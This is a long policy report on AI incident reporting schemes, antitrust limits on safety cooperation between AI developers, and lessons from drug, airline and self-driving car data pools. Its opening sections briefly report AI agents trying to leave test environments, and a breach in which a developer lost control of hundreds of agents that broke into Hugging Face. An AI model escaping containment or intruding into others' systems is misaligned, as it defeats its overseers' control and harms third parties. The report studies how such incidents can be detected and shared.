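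Pooling test results helps firms detect rare behaviour if their agents behave alike. Suppose an agent tries to leave its test environment on average once in 500 runs. A firm that carries out 200 runs has a 67% chance of never seeing it. If ten such firms pool their results, they should expect about four attempts, and the chance that they all miss the behaviour falls to about 2%. If only one firm's model behaves this way, the other nine firms' runs don't improve the chance of detecting it.

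SAFE's main weakness is legal. A private coalition cannot waive a regulator's penalties the way the FAA waives its own for many pilots who report to NASA. The alliance says SAFE would respect existing legal, contractual and regulatory obligations, so a company that reported a breach in confidence could still face a lawsuit or regulatory action over it.

Developers have reason to worry about this because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, disclosed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies over how they contain and disclose agent incidents. According to AI Central, the agency plans to compel testimony from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. METR had audited several of the incidents, so a body that analysed reports for SAFE might face similar demands.

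SAFE has the same problem as the open pool in the two-firm example, because a company could use the published tests and settings without reporting any of its own failures.

In early September the alliance's site, *AI security has to be built in the open*, still presented SAFE as a proposal open for comment. The alliance had not yet adopted the governing body and rules needed to exchange incident reports.

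### What existing reporting laws leave out

If companies do not report their failures voluntarily, governments can require them to. Governments already had some reporting rules before July, but those rules did little in the Hugging Face case. Zaheed Kara explains why in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published on 18 September by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation.

California requires developers to report serious AI incidents, but state officials said the breach did not meet the threshold, even though a developer had lost control of hundreds of agents that then broke into another company. OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry.

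Kara makes seven recommendations, most of which answer a difficulty in the 2026 cases:

| Recommendation | Difficulty it addresses |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | A failed escape has no victim to publicise it |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The breaches disclosed in July happened during tests, not in products on sale |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | Investigations of the Hugging Face breach were voluntary and left important questions open |
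| Make it easier to trace an agent to its developer | Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | Investigators cannot reconstruct what agents did without records |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Developers may stay silent for fear of penalties |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and spread the lessons | EU rules let a notification stop at the regulator |

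Kara's near-miss proposal conflicts with the Frontier Model Forum's view that near misses belong in voluntary channels. The July breach weakens the Forum's position because the voluntary channel already existed and did not bring the early cases to light. But Kara's proposal could produce a very large number of reports. In February 2026 NASA issued about one alert for every 250 reports it received, and it needs trained analysts to find the reports that matter. A regulator without such staff could end up like the FAA in Washington, which had records of thousands of close approaches that nobody had counted.

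Much depends on what counts as a near miss. In July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, there was no agreed definition even of an AI incident. A broad definition of a near miss would include every blocked request for a forbidden file. A narrower one might cover only attempts that reached a system outside the developer's control, such as those by Trajectory's agents on Epoch's website.

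New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a high threshold for reporting. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains that developers of the largest models must report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours. The term covers loss of control over a model, or theft of one, that causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that hurt nobody would meet neither of those tests. The reports will be exempt from public records requests, which may make companies more candid, but rivals will learn from them only if officials share the lessons.

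### Safe harbours and bonds

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions. Kara suggests piloting one to encourage frank and early reports. An earlier proposal, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also recommended liability safe harbours for developers that take part in a reporting scheme.

A safe harbour for AI developers could let a company escape responsibility for a reckless test by reporting it. To prevent this, it could copy the exclusions in the FAA's waiver for pilots, which does not protect deliberate breaches. Those exclusions would be harder to apply to AI developers, though. Regulators can tell fairly easily whether a pilot meant to leave an assigned altitude, whereas OpenAI deliberately left safeguards off for a test but did not intend what followed.

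The earlier proposal also described a bond-like scheme in which each developer would pay a sum before joining and get it back in stages as long as it took part in good faith. In the two-firm example, contributing to an open pool cost each firm 2. If a silent firm forfeited a deposit of more than 2, contributing would be the better choice whatever the other firm did. The scheme would still face the problem of detection, because someone would have to tell whether a silent firm was withholding incidents or had none to report.

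### The US government's reporting process

The White House took up the matter in October, after Anthropic's disclosure about the visa forms. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, Hoefer reports. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches to federal officials. The next day, three agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

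Senator Mark Warner also introduced a bill in July that would create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting another bill to expand incident reporting, possibly without her Republican co-author. Under both the federal process and the bills, companies would report to the government, so other developers would benefit only if officials then shared what they had learned, as NASA does with its alerts.

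### Singapore's proposal for a pilot

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed on 28 October that countries exchange information about AI incidents. He was speaking at an online meeting of leaders hosted by Norway and Finland. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that he drew on international aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Interested countries would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to exchange. They would then test a secure way to collect and share that information before considering a wider exchange.

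Wong pointed out that most knowledge about the safety of these models comes from their developers, although businesses and governments use them every day and see failures too. His pilot could gather those users' reports, which the Forum's agreement does not cover. A hospital whose AI agent nearly deleted patient records could report the event even if the developer never heard about it. But users would rarely know why an agent acted as it did, because the developer has the records of how the model was trained and tested.

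Starting with categories is sensible, because eTOX spent years matching the terms pathologists used. Singapore also has some experience with pooled data, having helped finance MITRE's aviation trial in the Asia Pacific region. But so far the pilot is only a proposal. Wong asked willing countries to join but did not name any, and developers, who hold the most useful evidence, would still have to agree to contribute.

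In November, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, made a looser promise to give early warnings of emerging threats when they signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that Google and Meta had not signed, and that it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

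### The standards body planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies began discussing the body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a September essay calling for developers to coordinate on testing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. According to accounts from later that month, the body still had no chief executive and only a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, and its launch was planned for early 2027 at the latest.

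*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (Li Jia, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, gives the fullest account of the plan. The authority would support outside testing of models before release, accredit auditors and work out how companies should carry out their existing voluntary promises. It would also set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents. A common reporting format would make incidents at different companies easier to compare. The Forum's agreement has not visibly achieved this, except in its draft scale for jailbreaks. Stan adds that the reports did not specify the body's enforcement powers.

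The companies had wanted a body with federal oversight. By Li's account, the White House drafted an order for one, but the effort stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang publicly objected to new AI regulation. Officials then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first. The planners did not expect to include Meta or most developers of open models in the first round of assessments, so some people in the industry feared that the authority could become a barrier to entry. Incident rules would also be less effective if they excluded companies whose agents could cause the same kinds of breach.

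Working group members disagreed about whether the authority should run tests itself. The US government already has a testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but some members doubted it had enough resources. One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and officials sometimes set up new institutions in response to public worry without solving the problem.

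Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX accepted a White House deadline of 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors and announce controls meant to stop their models from getting into computer systems unexpectedly. An auditor working for several of these companies might notice the same fault at each, but none of the milestones Reuters lists would require anyone to tell the other companies.

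## Antitrust law and safety cooperation among competitors

Companies that warn their rivals about dangers must still obey antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree on. A group that meets to discuss safety could end up agreeing on prices or launch dates. In 2026 this risk caused a public dispute over AI, because some developers wanted to discuss slowing development as well as exchanging warnings.

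### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the ban only to unreasonable restraints. Holland & Knight, a law firm that has analysed the AI companies' plans, describes two tests courts use.

Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning a court condemns them without examining their effects. They include agreements among competitors to fix prices, rig bids, divide up markets or limit output. Courts judge most others under the *rule of reason*, which has three steps. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies must then show a benefit to competition, such as a better or cheaper product. The plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the benefit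 in a less restrictive way.

If a passenger sued the ASIAS airlines for sharing their average rate of unstable approaches, the passenger would probably fail to show harm to competition, because the average contains no information about fares and each airline still decides where and how often to fly. If the airlines had instead shared next summer's planned fares, the passenger could easily show harm, and the airlines could not claim that safety required it.

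Good intentions do not make an agreement that directly restricts competition lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a professional body had forbidden engineers to bid against one another on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because it rested on the assumption that competition itself was unreasonable. Sharing safety data can improve each company's product while the companies keep competing. An agreement to slow development could produce its benefit only by limiting competition, so a safety defence of it would be much closer to the engineers' argument.

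Joint safety work can also turn into an agreement to delay. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the main US carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had used a joint programme on equipment to reduce exhaust pollution to avoid competing on that equipment and to delay its introduction. The companies settled without a trial, so no court decided whether the accusation was true.

### How drug and airline pools limit the risk

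Written limits on a data pool's purpose keep members away from commercial subjects. The kidney consortium's members agreed on a list of markers, but each company still decided what to do with its own drugs. ASIAS forbids its members to use the data to compete.

Lawyers help draft and enforce these limits. Contreras, for example, was counsel to two of the drug consortia. Industry groups commonly have a lawyer review the agenda and attend the meeting to stop any conversation that strays into prices or product plans.

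A custodian and aggregated results also reduce the antitrust risk, because a company can't adjust its prices or plans to a rival's figures if it never sees them. US agencies once set conditions for surveys of prices and wages in health care. A third party had to run the survey, the data had to be more than three months old, and each figure had to combine data from at least five providers, with none accounting for more than 25% of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it still shows how a pool can make its data less useful for coordination.

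Members of CAST, the partnership that acts on ASIAS findings, not only share data but also agree on remedies, though these are voluntary and concern matters such as warning software. An agreement among airlines to cut flights would be an agreement on output. When too many flights caused severe delays at Chicago O'Hare in 2004, the FAA called in the airlines and then limited arrivals by its own order.

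### What the research act and the 2014 statement protect

Congress passed the forerunner of the National Cooperative Research and Production Act in 1984 to encourage joint research. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying ventures under the rule of reason. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally recovers three times its loss, but a venture that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing its agreement pays only the actual loss, plus interest and costs.

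The Act covers the collection, exchange and analysis of research information, so it could probably cover a pool of old animal studies or a joint test of AI safeguards. It does not cover exchanges of cost, price or marketing information that the venture does not reasonably need. It also excludes most agreements that restrict a member's research outside the venture. A promise by AI developers to limit their own training runs would therefore probably get no protection, even as part of a joint safety project.

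The two agencies addressed a different kind of exchange, the sharing of cyber-threat information, in a joint policy statement on 10 April 2014. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, they considered such sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if properly designed. They had in mind technical material such as signs of an intrusion, the signatures of known attacks and defensive measures. A rival can learn nothing useful about prices, customers or strategy from a list of internet addresses that an attacker has used.

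The statement describes how the agencies see the law but does not create an exemption. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 does exempt private companies from antitrust law when they exchange cyber-threat indicators and defensive measures for security purposes. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, the Act was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and the House had voted to extend it to 2035. An AI developer could probably rely on this exemption to warn others about an intruder looking for model files. The exemption is harder to apply to a warning that a model can help design a biological weapon, because the danger comes from the model and not from an attack on a computer system.

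The FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors in December 2024 and began seeking comments on a replacement in February 2026. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* reported in July that they had not issued one. A research group had suggested protecting joint research by firms with a combined market share below 25%. That rule would probably do little for the largest AI developers, whose combined share is likely to be much higher.

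### The request for a waiver

In April 2026, before the dispute began, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said his team was already monitoring collaboration in AI. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that he declined to discuss the AI companies' exchange of information about copied models.

On 12 September Dario Amodei published the essay that made antitrust a public issue. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators would work inside each company, developers in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and limits, and governments would eventually cooperate worldwide. A company can admit evaluators without consulting its rivals, and Anthropic promised to do so alone. The legal difficulty lies in coordination among developers, which could include limits on the computing power used for training.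 It could also include common checkpoints, so that a model able to break into software would have to pass agreed safety tests before its developer trained it further.

Amodei suggested that the government might mediate the discussions or "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Slowing the frontier, the subject of the essay, would require the companies to be able to act together on what they discuss, whereas the word "conversations" suggests a request for permission to share information.

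OpenAI took a different position. Two days after the essay, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would not wait for an exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, its policy chief, said its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not need one. Asianet Newsable, citing Bloomberg, says the talks appeared to concern safety cooperation, not a wider agreement to slow development. If so, OpenAI and Anthropic may both have been right, because they were describing different activities.

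Lehane cited airlines as a precedent, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Spanish version of another Bloomberg report. The example supports the kind of talks he described but not a slowdown, since airlines did not use ASIAS to agree on how many flights to run.

### What current and former officials said

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 15 September that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging". He feared that the largest companies would use safety rules to keep out competitors. His argument is strong against an agreement on checkpoints, because the companies that write the tests could choose ones that suit their own models. It applies less well to a warning about a jailbreak, which smaller developers could also receive.

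Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open to the companies. He said on 17 September that the administration was considering updating the 2014 cyber statement to cover AI. He added that any frontier developer with a concern could have a meeting, but that none had asked for one. Koenig (2026) reported on 7 October, in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, that AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have approached regulators after Woodward spoke, or may have gone to other officials.

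Two Biden administration officials also opposed an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC, argued that existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division, said that companies did not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that antitrust law did not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Khan's point addresses who should restrain a careless developer, but it doesn't help a developer that wants to know which warnings it may send.

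Other critics suspected the companies' motives. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology firms fear a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

### The Banks–Schiff exemption

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, had proposed an exemption two months before Amodei's essay. On 13 July they submitted it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The amendment's text, which follows *Senate Resolution 801* in the Congressional Record for 13 July 2026, is broader than reports suggested. Those reports described a narrow measure that would let companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data.

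Its first part would protect companies that exchange information about listed AI security risks in good faith and only for security purposes. The risks include AI helping to make weapons, escaping human oversight and improving AI without human involvement in ways that create such dangers. They overlap heavily with the Frontier Model Forum's capabilities of concern. Its second part would protect companies that coordinate a delay or limit on the development or release of AI, provided they first send the Attorney General written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. They would not need the Attorney General's approval.

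| | Sharing information | Coordinating a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the Attorney General | not required | required in advance |
| Purpose | protecting against a listed risk | reducing a listed risk |
| Express ban on using it for price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts | yes | no |
| Who must prove that the exemption applies | the company | the company |

Even without the ban, companies could not simply fix prices under the second part, because they would have to prove that they acted only to reduce a security risk. However, a joint delay itself limits output, so a court would have to decide whether the companies' commercial interest in delay was more than "insubstantial". The notice would also be exempt from disclosure, which would make it harder for outsiders to challenge.

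The amendment would help companies that share evidence of copied models, because it treats systematically questioning a model to replicate its abilities as unauthorised access. But such questioning would be a listed risk only if it created one of the other serious dangers or benefited a hostile state or an entity that state owned, controlled or directed. A private Chinese developer would not automatically count as such an entity.

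The amendment did not reach a vote. On 14 July the Senate failed, by 50 votes to 46, to begin debating the defence bill, for reasons unrelated to AI. On 23 July the two senators introduced a separate bill, S. 5105. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) presented it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, and an industry association quoted by Capitol Releases praised it for building on the 2015 cyber law. PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* lists the bill as still with the Senate Judiciary Committee.

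Accounts of the defence bill differ. Bloomberg's source said in September that the bill now included the exemption. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, before further negotiations. The bill was still unfinished in late November (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*), so the exemption was not yet law. House and Senate negotiators could still include it in the final text. If they do not, the separate bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

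### The consumer lawsuit

On 18 September four people who paid for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, which would make subscriptions less valuable. They want three times their losses and an order ending the alleged agreement, and hope to represent subscribers nationwide.

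Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and other executives' supportive replies as acceptance. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which closely follows the reasoning in the engineers' case. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

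The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement. Executives can support an idea in public without promising one another to carry it out. Each company may also have its own reasons to slow down, as OpenAI did when it paused some training after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Similar behaviour by competitors does not by itself prove a conspiracy. The plaintiffs' best evidence may be the timing, because Lehane confirmed the three-company safety talks only three days after the essay. But if the talks were about jailbreaks and tests, they would not show an agreement on pace.

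The suit also cites the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking an antitrust risk. If courts accept that argument, companies may become reluctant to ask officials what the law allows. That could discourage even the narrow cybersecurity exchanges that the FTC and the Justice Department approved in 2014.

### Guidance or an exemption

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published antitrust experts' views on the question. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. One warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition at all, and feared that officials would then do the same for other social goals. The Chamber is a business lobby, but its contributors did not simply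 endorse what the companies wanted.

Guidance could be a new policy statement or a *business review letter*, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a company's proposed plan. The companies would have to define their plan precisely, and the department could reply without waiting for Congress. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already leave more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

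The main weakness of guidance is that it does not bind private plaintiffs, such as those in *Buist*, or state governments. Courts may find it persuasive, but they can disagree with it. Officials can also withdraw it, as they did with the collaboration guidelines in 2024. Only Congress can give companies firm protection, but an exemption written in 2026 might be too broad, or might be out of date within a few years. Guidance is probably enough for exchanges of jailbreaks and attack signatures, where the legal risk is already low. It is not enough for an agreement to slow AI development, because no agency statement can make an illegal agreement legal.

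### Where capabilities of concern fall

Sharing safety information is easy to separate from slowing development when the information is a jailbreak. A company can test the method on its own model and fix the weakness without learning what its rivals plan to sell. The separation is less clear for capabilities of concern, because the most useful warning often describes an unreleased product.

A developer that finds its next model can break into well-defended computer networks might tell two rivals which test revealed the ability, so that they can run the test on their own models. This looks like ordinary safety information. If the developer adds that the model will go on sale in six weeks, it has disclosed a launch plan. If the three companies then agree not to release such a model before spring, they have limited output. All of this could happen in one meeting, and each step might seem a natural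 response to the one before.

| What the rivals do | Closest comparison | Likely legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange jailbreaks and signs of attack | cyber-threat sharing | low |
| Develop a common test for a dangerous ability | joint research | low if each company decides how to use it |
| Share results for an unreleased model | product plans | moderate, and higher if the message names the developer or gives dates |
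| Agree which safeguards a dangerous ability requires | industry standards | depends on whether the standard limits products or excludes rivals |
| Agree to delay training or release | limits on output | high without an exemption or a government order |

The developers could leave out the launch date and send results through a custodian, which might announce only that a member's model had passed a certain test. In a pool of 46 airlines, that would hide the source fairly well. But if only three developers have models strong enough to pass, each of the other two knows that the result came from one of two companies. The custodian could wait until the model is on sale to announce the result, but the others would then get much less advance warning.

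Companies can also limit who receives the information. The Banks–Schiff amendment would require "reasonable internal controls" on its use, and a developer could keep rivals' results away from the staff who set prices and plan launches. But safety staff need to tell those same people when a model is too dangerous to release. A developer acts lawfully if it hears a rival's warning, tests its own model and decides for itself to wait. If three developers do this in the same month, a plaintiff could present their pauses as evidence of an agreement, as in *Buist*. Each company would need records showing that its own test results led to the decision.

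## What the lasting exchanges have in common

Firms that may lawfully share safety data often choose not to. Three of the drug and airline pools have nevertheless kept going, in some form, for more than 15 years:

| | Kidney-marker consortium | eTOX and its successor eTRANSAFE | ASIAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wanted the result | Drug companies, with the FDA's encouragement | Drug companies' toxicologists, with EU support | The FAA and airlines |
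| Who held the data | Each company, with C-Path coordinating | Lhasa | Airlines' own servers at first, then MITRE |
| What members withheld | The identity of their own compounds | 39% of drug structures in eTOX; 91% of the studies donated by eTRANSAFE's midpoint | Names of airlines and crews |
| What protected contributors | Tests mostly on well-known poisons | Tiers of access and secrecy agreements | Limits on use, and records that stay out of the FAA's hands |
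| Format | Shared grades for tissue damage | Its own vocabulary, later SEND | A common vocabulary that MITRE applies |
| Membership | 16 companies early on, five now | 13 companies in eTOX | 4 to 11 airlines in 2007, 45 now |
| What contributors got back | Accepted tests, which non-members can also use | A searchable archive and prediction software | Comparison with the industry average, and shared remedies |

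The kidney consortium shrank while ASIAS grew to its current list of 45 commercial airlines. The kidney group is still active, and *Immunoaffinity proteomics for kidney injury biomarkers in male beagle dogs* (Adedeji, McDuffie et al.) acknowledges its members' money and work. But a company can use a qualified marker without joining the consortium, whereas an airline has to join ASIAS to compare itself with the rest of the industry.

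eTOX offered its contributors a different kind of benefit. According to *The eTOX Data-Sharing Project to Advance in Silico Drug-Induced Toxicity Prediction*, old animal studies were sometimes hard to get at even inside the company that owned them. A company that handed over its paper reports could therefore gain from its own contribution. Pools seem to keep members best when outsiders can't get the benefit or when members gain from their own data, though three cases are too few to be sure.

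Six other conditions might explain why these pools lasted: a regulator that rewards or requires the result, a trusted custodian, data that firms can separate from their commercial secrets, protection from punishment, a data standard, and a harm that damages the whole industry's reputation. A condition is not essential if a pool succeeded without it. Success here means producing something useful that no member could have produced alone.

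### Regulators and custodians

The kidney consortium needed a regulator because it was seeking a regulator's decision, but eTOX did not need one. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* traces eTOX to 2008, when safety scientists at several drug companies realised that together they had the largest collection of unpublished, high-quality animal toxicity data. No regulator made them share it. They hoped to predict toxicity better, and *eTRANSAFE* adds that companies wanted to lower the cost of developing drugs.

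Public money is more common than regulatory pressure, and it supported both eTOX and ASIAS. Officials can also bring rivals together. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Art of Managing Complex Collaborations* describes a biomedical consortium that formed in 2006 after the director of the US National Institutes of Health convened the FDA and the drug industry's trade association. Even with that backing, the negotiations were complicated, and members struggled to balance their common and competing interests.

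Some pools have succeeded without a custodian that holds everyone's raw data. The kidney companies analysed their own rat data, and MELLODDY's members kept their records in-house, although they still relied on a central server.

Even with a custodian, companies may withhold their most useful records. *Perspective on Data‐Sharing Requirements for the Necessary Evolution of Drug Development* describes two university programmes that act as honest brokers for clinical trial data, one at Yale for Johnson & Johnson and one at Duke for Bristol Myers Squibb. Both released only low-risk data on drugs already approved by regulators. Lhasa met the same reluctance from companies during eTRANSAFE.

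### Commercial secrets and punishment

Every drug or airline pool that succeeded had some way of separating safety data from commercial secrets. The kidney group used familiar poisons, and ASIAS removes the airline's name. Another method is to use products that nobody plans to sell. In 2005, fifteen drug companies set up PredTox, a European project that looked for early genetic signs of drug damage. *Decreased translation of Dio3 mRNA is associated with drug-induced hepatotoxicity* reports that the companies gave rats 14 compounds that had already failed because they harmed the liver or kidneys. Rivals could learn little from these compounds about the drugs a company still hoped to sell.

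This separation becomes harder as the work gets closer to a product. *Establishing Precompetitive Collaborations to Stimulate Genomics-Driven Product Development* (2011), a National Academies workshop summary, reports that some speakers wanted companies to share even the first trials that show whether a new drug works in patients. Another speaker, Eck, objected that a drug that passed such a trial would immediately become generic, so any company could sell it. No company would then pay for the large final trials, because the firms would have given away the reward that justified sharing the risk of failure.

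Protection from punishment mattered much more to airlines than to drug companies. A company that donates a ten-year-old rat study is usually not admitting a violation, so eTOX could concentrate on secrecy, but pilots' reports often describe a broken rule. AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program* says that American and Delta had at one point left ASAP because of concern that pilots who reported mistakes might still be punished. The Transportation Department's inspector general also found that some employees mistook the programme for an amnesty, and that the FAA's guidelines did not make clear which incidents the programme excluded.

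### Formats and reputation

Members of eTOX and ASIAS did not always describe events in the same words, so both exchanges had to translate what they received into common terms. A standard therefore makes a pool cheaper and its results more reliable, but rivals can start without one if someone pays for the translation.

The airlines had a shared reputation to protect. Passengers who are afraid of flying may avoid every airline, so each carrier had an interest in preventing its competitors' crashes. ASIAS's *About* begins its history with two crashes in 1996, ValuJet 592 and TWA 800, which together killed 340 people. In February 1997 a White House commission told the FAA to cut the fatal accident rate fivefold within ten years. The government and the airlines formed CAST later that year, and CAST's need for more data led to ASIAS.

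eTOX had no comparable disaster behind it. Its members expected cheaper and better safety testing. Money was also the motive for a pool that MITRE helped the US health department to launch in 2012, in which private insurers and public agencies compare data to detect fraud. An insurer loses money to false claims whether or not the public ever hears about them. A threat to the whole industry's reputation can start a pool, but ordinary savings can do so too.

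### Crash data from self-driving cars

Companies that develop self-driving cars have largely not pooled their crash records, although their cars meet the same rare dangers on public roads. The driving data they publish come mostly from ordinary trips. For *My Precious Crash Data* (2025), Sandhaus, Hwang and colleagues interviewed 12 people from 12 organisations in 2023 to find out why companies don't share crash data. Six worked for established carmakers or a parts supplier, and the other six came from specialised organisations, including a university.

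All the interviewees saw benefits in sharing. One thought it made no economic sense for so many companies to send test cars around the San Francisco Bay Area to collect the same data. The interviewees also thought companies could overcome the usual practical objections. Most of their employers already blurred faces to protect privacy, for example, and Sandhaus and colleagues suspect that privacy is sometimes an excuse for not sharing.

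The interviewees worried more about what a rival could learn from the records. A company has to decide which events count as dangerous before it can search for them. One team looked for images of a person lying on the ground, because cyclists and motorcyclists often end up there after a collision. A rival that received those clips could work out the rule and copy it. Records can also reveal how a company's sensors work, including those on prototypes it has never sold.

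Records of failures are even more sensitive. One interviewee described going through the images that her company's software had misread, working out why, adding similar images to the training data and testing the software again. The resulting collection shows a competitor where the software is weak and how to fix the same weakness in its own software. It is also expensive to build. Her company had 600 to 700 people in the United States labelling data. Some interviewees also feared legal trouble, because the recordings may show who was to blame for a crash.

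An airline that learns how often a rival's pilots land too fast gains little that helps it sell tickets. But a self-driving car company sells the ability to drive safely, so the lessons in its crash records are part of its product, and rivals could still use them if the company's name were removed. I think this best explains why self-driving car companies don't pool these records, and it matches the one condition that all the drug and airline pools met.

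Companies also lacked a common definition of a safety-critical event and any promise of protection from lawsuits. California requires them to report crashes, but Sandhaus and colleagues say the reports leave out the detailed movement data that engineers need, and companies rarely volunteer more than the rules require. The industry did have a reputation to protect. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and General Motors' Cruise had to reduce its fleet after incidents in 2023, but neither event led to a pool like ASIAS.

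The study has limits. The researchers found participants through personal contacts, who may be more willing than most to talk about company practices, and included only Western views. They relied on interviews and did not observe participants at work. Most interviewees were engineers and researchers, not the lawyers or executives who would probably decide whether to join a pool. Companies may also have been unusually protective in 2023, when Waymo laid off staff and another developer, Argo AI, had already closed.

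### What carmakers were willing to pool

Conventional carmakers do pool some safety data. NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* describes PARTS, a programme that the US road safety regulator and a group of carmakers modelled on ASIAS and started in 2018, with MITRE as custodian. The Transportation Department pays the whole cost, but the regulator has only one vote, and the members decide by consensus. According to MITRE's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety* (2024), the department sees only combined results, while each carmaker also receives a private comparison of its own vehicles with the average.

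For the second PARTS study, published in January 2025, nine carmakers supplied data on about 98 million vehicles, and NHTSA supplied records of 21.1 million police-reported crashes. MITRE linked the two datasets to see whether cars with features such as automatic emergency braking crashed less often. About 2.1 million of the vehicles in those crashes were relevant to the study. The study found that automatic braking cut rear-end crashes by about half.

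The carmakers in PARTS mainly had to report which vehicles had which features, and buyers can already learn much of that from a brochure. The crash records came from the police, so PARTS could study crashes without asking any company for its list of software failures. Ford and Toyota belong to PARTS, and Sandhaus and colleagues thank people from both for taking part in their study or helping to find participants. A company may be willing to pool one kind of safety data and refuse to share another.

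NHTSA hopes that PARTS will one day cover automated driving. Sandhaus and colleagues suggest that companies in that industry share dangerous scenarios without the recordings. If a car nearly hits a cyclist who swerves around an open door, its developer could recreate the street, the door and the cyclist's path in a simulator, where every company could test its own software. The others would not see how the first car's sensors or software had responded. They could still guess that its developer had struggled with such cases, unless a custodian collected scenarios from many firms and removed their names.

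Several interviewees were also more open to sharing with universities, which could improve their companies' reputations with less exposure to competitors. Another option is federated learning, which MELLODDY used. One interviewee said federated learning had improved medical algorithms by 30 to 40%. MELLODDY's gains were far smaller, and although the figures may not measure the same thing, companies should not count on the larger one.

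### Consortia that failed or disappointed

Researchers have written far more about consortia that work than about those that fail. Greene's *Internal Strains Block Joint Biotech Research* is an exception. This old article reported that drug companies had failed to form a consortium for basic biotechnology research, apparently because scientific cooperation conflicted with financial competition. Drug companies later formed many consortia, so an industry that fails to cooperate in one decade may succeed in another.

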